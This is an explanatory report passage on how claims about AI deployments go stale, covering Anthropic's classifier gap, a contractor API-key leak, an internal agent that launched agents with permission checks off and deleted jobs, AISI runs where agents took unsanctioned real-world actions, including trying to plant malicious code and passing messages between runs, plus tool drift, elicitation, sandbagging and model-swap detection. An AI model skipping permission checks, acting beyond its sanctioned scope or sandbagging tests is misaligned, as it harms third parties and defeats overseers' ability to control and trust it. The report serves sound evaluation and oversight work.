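Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could have a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming (authorised attempts to provoke harmful answers) and 62 from other work. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

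This is fairly reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers ask dangerous questions as part of their work, so a malicious contractor's transcripts would look much like everyone else's. Finding no problems in a random sample of 30 is also consistent, at 95% confidence, with about 30 problem transcripts among the 378.

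Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects that getting serious help with a weapon would take sustained use. Mowshowitz is not convinced that sustained use is necessary, since someone who lacks one particular piece of knowledge might need only one answer. The review indicates that widespread misuse is unlikely, but it can't settle that disagreement.

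The February report left out the platforms. Anthropic now says that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has revised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Checking every safeguard on every product listed in the report could still have missed these platforms. The company also now considers it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

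### A contractor's key and an agent without a log

The same platforms had a second failure. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling vendors were using its models for purposes other than their assigned work. A few contractors had exploited a flaw in a platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model. The Next Web reports that this route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

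Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it from a tip and closed the route the same day. This fast response had little effect on the total exposure, because almost all of the contractors' two weeks of access to Mythos Preview came before the tip. Even an instant response would have shortened those 336 hours by less than half a percent.

The August report also describes an incident on Anthropic's own computers. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led that agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, which the company also did not monitor. One of them deleted a large number of other computing jobs, which is how staff found out.

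Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists. The missing record also delayed the discovery. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

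### Internet access that the testers intended

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar-looking incident in the same month, but with a different cause. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions.

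AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, also deliberately. Its statement of what the deployment made possible was correct, so an inspector who compared the configuration with the record would have found no discrepancy.

AISI's error was misjudging what the access would lead to. It had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The configuration stayed the same while the models became more capable, the reverse of the changes in the previous section.

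Internet access also let agents pass information from one run to another, as the shared memory store in the previous section did. AISI doesn't appear to have planned for this. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. A claim that each run was independent would have been false, even though the claim about internet access was true.

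AISI discovered the problem much sooner than Anthropic did. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system on the morning of the 28th. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. General network monitoring was enough to reduce the delay from months to days, even though AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. AISI is now adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring to these exercises and auditing past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

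### Had the claims ever been true?

| Claim | How long it was false | What exposed it | Wrong at birth or expired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test environments have no internet access | At least January to July 2026 | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Wrong at birth for each affected run |
| Anthropic vets everyone exempt from the biological classifiers | May 2025 to April 2026 | Not publicly explained | Wrong at birth |
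| Contractors can use models only for assigned work | Several weeks | An outsider's tip | Unclear |
| AISI's agents have internet access | Never | Not applicable | True throughout |

The classifier gap is the clearest case because it began when Anthropic first deployed models with the classifiers. The February report repeated the claim nine months later, when it was still false. Comparing the February configuration with the one at launch would have shown the same flag in both.

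In the test environments, each prompt contained a new claim about one run, and that claim was already false when the run began. It is less clear whether Irregular's environments had ever been isolated. A misunderstanding between the two companies suggests they hadn't, but Anthropic also refers to a misconfiguration, which someone could have introduced later, and it has not published the date the connection opened.

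If a software update created the flaw that the contractors used, an earlier claim that they could use only their assigned models stopped being true on the day of the update. If the flaw existed when the platform opened, the claim was never true, and the contractors were only the first people known to have used the flaw. Mythos Preview was reachable for only part of the time, so the models available through the flaw may have changed while the flaw stayed the same.

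The case of the agents on the sensitive cluster is the closest to configuration drift. Their instructions were left over from an earlier arrangement, and ai.rud.is concludes that nobody had revisited them. But the public accounts don't show whether those instructions had ever been safe on that cluster.

Claims about deployments may expire more often than these cases suggest. A later search is more likely to find a fault that lasted eleven months than one that an update removed after three days, which may leave almost no evidence. The cases also come from organisations that looked for problems and chose to publish them. Faults that cause no incident are probably more common than the public record suggests. When Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations after July, it found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, none of which had led to a compromise of outside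 systems.

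## How fast do the tools that AI systems rely on change?

Repeated measurement is better than published incidents for estimating how often claims about a deployment expire. Several researchers have measured how often publishers change the tools they offer through MCP. In the study that followed the most servers over time, about one server record in eight changed within 30 days, but three quarters of the servers didn't change in almost three months. It is much less clear how many of these changes let an AI system do something new.

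### Changes in the official registry

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compares 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, taken from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The snapshots cover 19,099 servers. Each server's record includes its version, where to find it and a description of at most 100 characters. Bharti, who runs a commercial scanner for MCP servers, checked whether any part of each record had changed, and separately whether the description had.

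Within 30 days, 11.9% of records and 3.3% of descriptions changed, counting changes that the publisher later reversed. The figure for records was fairly stable across three non-overlapping 30-day periods, at 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%.

A small group of servers accounts for most of the changes. Among the 18,748 servers with enough snapshots to compare, 75% never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. New servers changed most often, with 38 changes per 1,000 server-days in their first week and about 7 in their tenth (a server-day is one server observed for one day). Part of this drop occurs because Bharti could not follow the latest arrivals for ten weeks. Among the 5,594 servers that arrived early enough, the rate fell from about 20 to 7.

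A deployment that relies on recently published tools will therefore probably see more changes than the registry average. There are many such tools, since the registry grew from 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August (Afsar, 2026, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*).

The average may also be too low for the tools that people use. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those that run on a user's own machine and tried to start each one once. Of these, 48.8% completed the opening exchange with the test program, 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed for other reasons. Some records may be stable because the publisher has abandoned the server. A company has no reason to connect a server that doesn't start, so the servers it does connect could change at a higher rate than 11.9% a month, though neither study tested this.

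In Kraishan's count of the same registry, as in Bharti's, most servers stayed the same, although the two studies cover different periods and different parts of the record. Kraishan found that 51.1% of 8,900 servers had changed their description, software package or web address between versions, but this excludes servers with only one version. If those count as unchanged, the share falls to about 21% of all 21,643 servers in that snapshot.

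### Why the daily rate gives the wrong answer

The median rate of change in Bharti's data was 1.465% of records per day. It is tempting to turn this into a monthly figure by assuming that every record has a 98.535% chance of surviving each day unchanged:

1 − 0.98535^30 ≈ 35.8%.

This is three times the measured figure. The calculation treats every server as equally likely to change each day, so most changes would affect a server that had not changed before, but in fact the same servers change repeatedly. If one server in 100 changes every day and the other 99 never change, the daily rate is 1%, and the calculation predicts that 26 servers will have changed after 30 days, when only one has. In the registry, Bharti counted 15,805 changes to 4,652 servers, an average of 3.4 each.

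The error grows with time:

| Period | Records changed, predicted from the daily rate | Records changed, measured | Descriptions changed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 89-day figures are the least certain because they cover only servers that were in the registry near the start of the study, when the registry was much smaller.

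Publication dates can also give a misleading picture of how many existing servers changed. At the end of the study, 36.7% of servers had a current version less than 30 days old, but that share includes servers that had just joined the registry.

The same mistake can distort a shelf-life estimate. If every record had a 1.465% chance of changing each day, the probability that a record was still current would fall below 95% after about three and a half days. Bharti's data give a better estimate for older servers. Of those that had not changed between 30 April and 29 June, only 4.4% changed in the following 29 days, so their records met the 95% standard for about a month. Of those that had changed, 31.2% changed again, which implies a shelf life of about four days if their rate was constant. These shelf lives apply to the text of a record, which may change without affecting what an assistant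 can do.

### What kinds of change publishers make

For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers from npm, a public library of JavaScript software, and compared each server's original tools with its latest ones. Publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. These figures cover each server's whole published history, which may be short or long, so they don't give a monthly rate.

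Liu and colleagues sorted the changes into 18 patterns, some of which combine several simpler changes. The most common include new descriptions, new tools and new optional inputs. The patterns affect an affordance claim in different ways:

| Change | Effect on the actions available to an assistant |
|---|---|
| New description of a tool or input | No direct effect, but the model may choose different actions |
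| New tool | Can add actions |
| New input to an existing tool | Can add actions without adding a tool |
| Looser limits on an input | Can add actions |
| Stricter limits on an input | Removes actions |
| Replaced tool | Can add some actions and remove others |
| Withdrawn tool | Removes actions |

Servers tend to grow. Liu and colleagues found that the average numbers of tools and inputs both rose over successive versions. Among 861 servers that state a number of tools in their description, Bharti found that the number went up 248 times and down 17 times. Most of the changes were small, although one server went from 8 tools to 27 in a day. Publishers may be quicker to advertise new tools than to admit withdrawing existing ones, so the true ratio is probably less lopsided. Growth mainly risks making negative claims false, such as the retailer's claim that its assistant cannot move money.

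Changes to tools can also make an assistant worse at its job. Liu and colleagues had an AI model modify 123 servers to imitate real updates while keeping their original functions. They then gave 12 models the same tasks with the old and new tools. After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4's average task-completion score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10, and adding tools hurt performance the most. A claim that an assistant can do something, such as book a train, may remain true, but the assistant may be less likely to find the steps needed to do it.

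### Different answers from the same version

A registry record doesn't show how a tool responds when an assistant calls it. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the responses of 59 tools on 16 published servers. They chose tools that only read data and needed no credentials, fixed the version of each server and recorded the answers to a set of test calls. Over the next eleven weeks, they repeated the same calls eleven times. Some tools give varying answers to the same call, so the researchers counted a tool as changed only if its later answers differed from the first ones by more than its initial variation.

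Seven tools changed, although the version numbers of all 16 servers stayed the same:

- Three tools reported weather or air quality. They gave new answers because conditions had changed, as they should.
- One tool recommended pages from Amazon Web Services' documentation. Its answers moved further and further from the originals, reaching the maximum distance on the study's scale by day 55. Two other tools on that server didn't change. Chen and colleagues attribute the shift to the documentation service that the tool queries, but did not identify the cause.
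- Three tools changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers on the measuring machine. The servers rely on a software library and accept a wide range of its versions. The reinstall apparently fetched a different version, which worded its error messages differently.

Four of the seven changes therefore came from outside the measuring machine, and none of the seven shows that a tool gained a new power. But the reinstalled tools show that a tool's behaviour can change even when its version number doesn't. The retailer could fix the version of every server it uses and still run different code after a routine reinstall.

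The seven tools that changed are also 11.9% of the 59, but the match with the registry figure is a coincidence, and it would be wrong to treat this share as a rate. Four of the seven had changed within 24 hours and the other three by day 22. No others changed in the remaining eight weeks.

Chen and colleagues excluded three other tools because the apparent changes came from the test set-up. Two had never worked, and only the error changed. The third lists the directories a file server may open. After a rename on the measuring machine, it listed two directories instead of one, although both probably led to the same files. Excluding this change was reasonable in a study of publishers' servers, but a deployment includes the machine it runs on, so anyone checking a claim about which files an assistant can open would want to know about it.

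### Servers that disappear

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, scanned the internet for MCP servers that accept connections over the web. Of 464 servers that responded on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. This figure comes from a single pair of scans and may include servers that were only slow or briefly offline.

Servers on an established hosting platform seem to last longer. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 servers on the platform Smithery every week and found that the share available fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. Padilla's population probably mixes many short-lived experiments with more durable services, so compounding its three-day loss of 41.6% would repeat the error in the registry calculation. It would also imply that practically no servers were left after twelve weeks.

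The registry gives little sign of these failures, because a server can stop working while its record stays the same. By the end of Bharti's study, only 133 servers had left the registry.

A true claim that an AI system can't do something stays true when a server goes offline, but it can become false when the server returns. Suppose an inspector tests the retailer's assistant while the parcel-lookup server is offline and finds no way to send data out. The finding is correct that afternoon but becomes false when the server returns, even if the retailer has changed nothing.

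### A deployment with ten tools

Suppose that an assistant uses ten tools, each from a different server, and that each server has an 11.9% chance of a changed record within 30 days. If the servers change independently, the chance that no record changes is

0.881^10 ≈ 28%.

If only the descriptions matter, the chance that none of the ten changes is 0.967^10, or about 71%. The calculation would be wrong for ten tools from the same server, because the 11.9% applies to a server's record and not to each tool. Those tools share one record, which has an 88% chance of staying the same.

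Because a few servers produce most of the changes, the average of 28% hides large differences between deployments. It would be about right for ten servers that somebody picked at random, since the 11.9% already averages over busy and quiet ones. But operators choose their servers, and they could look up which ones have changed recently. Using Bharti's rates for older servers over 29 days gives a wide range:

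| Ten servers | Calculation | Chance that no record changes |
|---|---|---|
| None changed in the previous two months | 0.956^10 | 64% |
| Two changed in the previous two months | 0.956^8 × 0.688^2 | 33% |
| All changed in the previous two months | 0.688^10 | 2% |

These rates come from 3,492 servers that were in the registry from the start of the study. They exclude servers added later, which change more often.

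Servers may also change together, so the formula's assumption that they change independently may not hold. One publisher can update several servers on the same day, and one library can alter tools on more than one server, as happened after Chen and colleagues' reinstall. If changes cluster, the chance of a month with no changes is higher than the formula gives, but a month with any change is more likely to have several.

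Real deployments may have far more than ten tools. Among the servers that Afsar could start, the median server offered 8 tools and the average was 14, so an assistant connected to ten servers of average size would have about 140. The number of records the operator has to watch depends on the number of servers, but a change to one record could affect dozens of tools.

### From changed records to changed permissions

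A changed record is a reason to recheck an assistant's permissions, but it doesn't show that they changed. The only difference may be a new version number, and most rewritten descriptions probably leave the permissions as they were.

Ameur and colleagues came closest to measuring changes in what tools allow. They compared successive releases of 39 server packages published between January 2025 and September 2026, and found 2,004 changes to the definitions of existing tools. Of these, 807 changed only a title or description, and the other 1,197 changed the inputs a tool accepts. Of those 1,197 changes, 580 kept every old call valid, and 412 of the 580 also allowed something new.

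New inputs, such as a limit on the number of search results, are often harmless. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 of the 580 changes added or widened an input that can affect what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. That is about 4% of all 2,004 changes. This figure is a minimum because it excludes changes that broke old calls, and it also excludes the 907 new tools that publishers added.

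Multiplying this 4% by the registry's 11.9% would not give a sound estimate of how often permissions grow. Ameur and colleagues chose official and popular servers, and they state that their results do not estimate how common such changes are. The changes are also concentrated, with two packages producing 62 of the 84 that an automatic first check flagged. One of the two added inputs for local file paths to 37 tools.

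Permissions can also change while the registry record stays the same. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the publisher of a remote server could add a payment function without updating its record. Bharti warns that some of the 75% of servers with unchanged records may have tools that now behave differently. The registry figures could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of changing permissions.

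The largest gap is that these studies follow tools, and none follows a real deployment's full set of permissions over time. They would miss a payment tool that the retailer connected, an employee's newly linked mailbox, six months of stored notes or a feature that the model's supplier switched on. The closest is *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset that links MCP servers to software projects whose configuration files name them. Such a file can show that a project declared a server, but not which permissions the connected accounts had.

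The existing measurements therefore can't establish how long the retailer's claim that its assistant cannot move money will stay true. Accounts, memory and settings also change, so the deployment is more likely to have changed than the figures for tools alone suggest. But most of those changes would have nothing to do with payments, so the claim could still be true after many of them.

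## How long does evidence about a model's abilities stay valid?

A model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them, so a test of those weights could remain informative for years, while a description of the tools around them may be out of date within a month. Evidence that a model can do something usually stays valid longer than evidence that it can't. A model that has broken into a practice network can do it again with the same weights, but one that failed may succeed next week, with no change to its weights, if somebody gives it a better prompt, more attempts or a larger budget.

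### Why a success outlasts a failure

A test result describes particular weights in a particular set-up. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, separate the details that identify a system, such as its version and parameters, from its operational context, which includes its tools, settings and the amount of computation it may use. A success shows that at least one context brings the ability out, and anyone who rebuilds that context with the same weights should see roughly the same success rate. After a failure, it remains possible that another context would bring the ability out, because testers can't try every context.

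A claim about a model's abilities can be wrong from the start if it relies on a task the model solved by guessing or by having seen the answer in training. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two independent runs. They also warn that newer models may have trained on some of the public problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

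A conclusion that a model lacks an ability can also gain support over time. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that put the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development at "very low". METR found the evidence inadequate. Some of it came from a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own later tests supported it and there were no public reports of the model automating any key field. Many people had used the model by then, so the lack of reports was some evidence that it couldn't do this.

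### What can overturn a failure

Testers can turn a model's failure into a success without repeating the original training. They can write a better prompt, build better software around the model (a scaffold), allow more attempts, add tools, or train the model a little further (fine-tuning).

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted such methods into five kinds. They compared the methods by estimating how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. A method that makes a model as good as one trained with five times the computation has a gain of 5.

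| Kind of method | Example | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% |
| Prompting | Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None |
| Scaffolding | Software that lets copies of a model divide up a task and learn from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None |
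| Choice of solution | Generating 100 answers and submitting the one that a second model rates highest | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% |
| Better data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% |

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the methods they examined improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and that fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They took the scores from other papers, so they have little confidence in any single figure. The gains also tend to be specific to certain tasks. But because the costs are low, people other than the developer can often improve a model, especially if they can download its weights.

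The 2023 figures are mainly of historical interest, since testers now routinely give models tools and let them reason at length. The improvements that matter for a test today are the ones its testers haven't tried. For example, in an MIT study from June 2025, models wrote their own training notes and used them to update their weights. According to Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, one small model went from solving none of the test puzzles to over 70%.

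A fine-tuned copy has different weights, so the original model's failure is still a fact about the original. But if outsiders can fine-tune the model, a safety case would also have to cover the copies they could make.

Extra help doesn't always raise a model's scores. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 written procedures for 15 hacking challenges and found no significant gain. The model already passed 77.8% of its attempts without them, which left little room for improvement, and three attempts per challenge could easily be too few to detect a modest effect.

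### How repeated attempts change a low success rate

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts at a task, a tester who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of seeing no success. The tester might report that the model can't do the task, although an attacker who makes 100 attempts would probably succeed. Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26%.

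The calculation assumes that somebody can recognise a success. This is easy if the task is to open a locked account, but harder if the model proposes 100 recipes for a chemical. A user who can't tell which recipe works and picks one at random still has a 2% chance of success.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps models to be told whether their answers are correct, using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They let models submit several answers to each question and counted it as solved if any answer was right. Compared with the first answer alone, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it.

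Independence is also a strong assumption. A 2% average could mean that a model has a 2% chance of solving each task, or that it always solves two tasks out of 100 and never the others. In the second case, the model would still solve only two tasks after 100 attempts at each.

Real models fall in between. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total amount of computation. Using the shorter runs raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where three of the newest models did worse. FrontierMath problems seem to need a long period of work, so restarting too often wastes effort.

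### Larger budgets for the same weights

The clearest recent evidence comes from tests that give the same model more computation per task. Testers usually measure this computation in tokens, which are words or parts of words that the model reads or writes. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, with token budgets well above the usual. They also let the models summarise earlier work when it grew too long and submit more than one answer.

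| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

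The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two tests varied widely between models. The small gain on TerminalBench is partly due to the high starting budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on that test by about 25%.

The low-budget and high-budget results in this study come from the same runs. McFadyen and colleagues recorded when each run first reached its best score, so the low-budget score shows what the run had achieved by an earlier point. If a tester had stopped a run at the low budget and concluded that the model couldn't solve a problem that it later solved, the claim would already have been wrong when the tester made it.

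*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for cyber attack and defence, recommends this kind of comparison because it keeps the model and the run the same. It also warns that the comparison can miss a gain. DeepSeek v4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but its original run had a low limit, so the record contained little extra work that could have shown a gain.

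Hacking tasks seem to benefit more than most from larger token budgets. In tests for AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford. The choice of budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the upward trend in this length was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

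But a model that runs out of budget would not necessarily have succeeded with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that used up its token budget in 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate. Testers therefore need to check whether a model's score is still rising as the budget grows.

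### Safety margins

A developer can allow for future elicitation by acting before a test score reaches the level it considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues call this a "safety buffer". A developer can also test the model under more favourable conditions than any user would have, as Anthropic did when it ran its cyber evaluations without classifiers.

AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate on a budget of 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. It also found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. There are about 4.6 doublings between 2 million and 50 million, so a margin based on this example would be about 5.4 points per doubling.

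Suppose a developer wants extra safeguards for any model that could reach 30% with 50 million tokens, but can test with only 12.5 million. The test is two doublings short, so the developer should add the safeguards once the model reaches about 19%. With a 2-million-token test, the threshold should be 5%. These figures are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the slope for each model and type of task, since HealthBench scores hardly rose with more tokens.

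This method covers a foreseeable increase in budget but not a new scaffold or fine-tuning method, because nobody has a curve for a method that doesn't exist yet. Davidson and colleagues also couldn't say how much improvement several methods would give together. A margin is therefore partly a guess, and it probably needs to be larger for a model with public weights, since the developer can't take them back if the guess is wrong.

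### When a model may be holding back

The reasoning so far depends on the model trying to succeed. If it recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, its failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and the test would reveal the skill 95% of the time if the model tried. If the model fails the test, the probability that it has the skill falls to about 5%. If there is also a 20% chance that a model with the skill would hold back, the same failure lowers the probability only to about 19%. If a model that holds back would do so on every test, repeating the test could never bring the probability below about 17%.

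There is some evidence that models can tell tests from real use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who worked on the coding model Composer, says the model can sometimes tell whether its environment is real and that it behaves differently in training than in production. This is a remark in an interview, and different behaviour doesn't necessarily mean the model is deliberately performing poorly. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) suggests that a model could learn to be more cautious in tests without aiming to deceive.

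A better prompt may not reveal a skill that a model is hiding, because the model still has to choose to try. Fine-tuning on correct solutions might, since it changes the weights directly, but a tester would need such solutions and couldn't be sure that the training had worked. A success is much less vulnerable to this problem, because a model can't easily fake a skill it lacks.

### The same name, different weights

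Test results only apply to a deployment if it uses the weights that the testers examined, and a product name doesn't guarantee this. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints (saved sets of weights) of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found that the earlier checkpoint completed one simulated network attack but got stuck on another, although its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both. Somebody who knew only the product name might credit the later success to better elicitation, when AISI had tested different weights.

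Many companies use models through an API, a service that takes in text and returns the model's answer, so they can't inspect the model's weights. The provider may replace the model with a cheaper one, store its weights at lower precision to save money (quantisation), or change the software that runs it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that even quantisation might inadvertently affect a model's safety.

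Providers can also change a model's answers by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### How statistical tests detect a swapped model

A user has to compare many answers to detect a swap, because most models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one sample of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the API, then test whether both samples could have come from the same source.

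Their best test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It adds the average match within the trusted sample to the average match within the API sample, then subtracts twice the average match between the samples:

distance = (match within trusted) + (match within API) − 2 × (match between them).

Suppose answers are 50 tokens long, and two answers from the same source match at 30 positions on average. If the API runs the trusted model, answers from different samples should also match at about 30 positions, so the distance is about 30 + 30 − 2 × 30 = 0. If they match at only 24 positions, the distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 12, the user can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two samples and count how often the shuffled samples are at least that far apart.

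With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected quantisation and watermarking (hidden marks in the text) 77.4% of the time at the median, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected nearly every swap between different models, but only about three quarters of the swaps between some closely related Llama models. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights that Meta had released. (An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a particular model.)

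The trusted sample can also come from the same API on an earlier date. This is the only option for most outsiders when a model's weights are secret. Comparing against an earlier sample can show that the model has changed since that date, but not that the provider was serving the right model then.

Later methods are cheap enough to run every hour. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints and recorded the probabilities the models gave to possible next tokens. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these changes, 34 affected models with public weights. One provider, Nebius, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly, but none of the providers they contacted gave details.

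If changes happened at random at that average rate, an endpoint would have a 95% chance of staying the same for about three weeks. But the rate depends heavily on the provider. Fireworks had nine suspected changes in 4.1 years of combined observation across its endpoints, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 years. At the average rate, the chance of seeing none in 6.9 years would be about 0.3%, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. An operator would do better to use its own provider's record than the average.

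Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities this method needs. The group's 2026 method needs only the model's answers. It searches for prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied. With the model's randomness set as low as possible, a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so a prompt that once produced both tokens now produces only one.

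With this method, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of them can be confirmed in the public log of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. From that day on, tests of the first model would not have supported any claim about what the deployment couldn't do, even if the operator's settings still contained the old name.

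These methods can detect a change but can't identify its cause. An alert may come from new weights, a new hidden instruction or different hardware. It also doesn't show whether the model has become more dangerous, so somebody has to find the cause or repeat the relevant tests.

A provider could also swap the model for only some requests. This is harder to detect because honest providers run the same model with different settings, which also change its answers, and a test that allows for those differences may miss a partial swap. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusted Gao and colleagues' test and the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) to tolerate variation among honest providers. The adjusted tests never detected a swap of 10% of requests.

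The new method in *API-TAIL* scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising, because a substitute model tends to produce a few of them. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time.

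In one realistic case, with the provider's default settings, the method never detected a 10% swap to the previous version of the Qwen model when the substitute's answers came from the developer's own platform. Even at 25%, it detected the swap only 7% of the time. It also needs the claimed model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a model whose weights are secret.

### Learning during deployment

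Most released models don't learn from their users. A memory feature may store notes, but the weights stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Oxford AIGI points out that safety testing relies on fixed weights, because they keep the deployed model the same as the tested one. If a model's weights change as people use it, test results apply only to the version that was tested.

*Real-time RL for Composer* says that Cursor already trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' interactions and produces a new checkpoint about every five hours. Cursor could therefore produce about 67 checkpoints during a two-week outside evaluation. It tests each candidate before releasing it, according to Daily Dose of Data Science's *RL course part 13*. But those tests are meant to catch regressions (things the model has become worse at), not improvements that could invalidate an earlier claim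 that the model can't do something harmful.

In Cursor's process, each checkpoint is a fixed set of weights that somebody could save and test. With fully continuous learning, there might be no fixed version to test. Oxford AIGI thought in January 2026 that such learning was still a long way off for the most advanced models, and Mint still described released weights as static in October.

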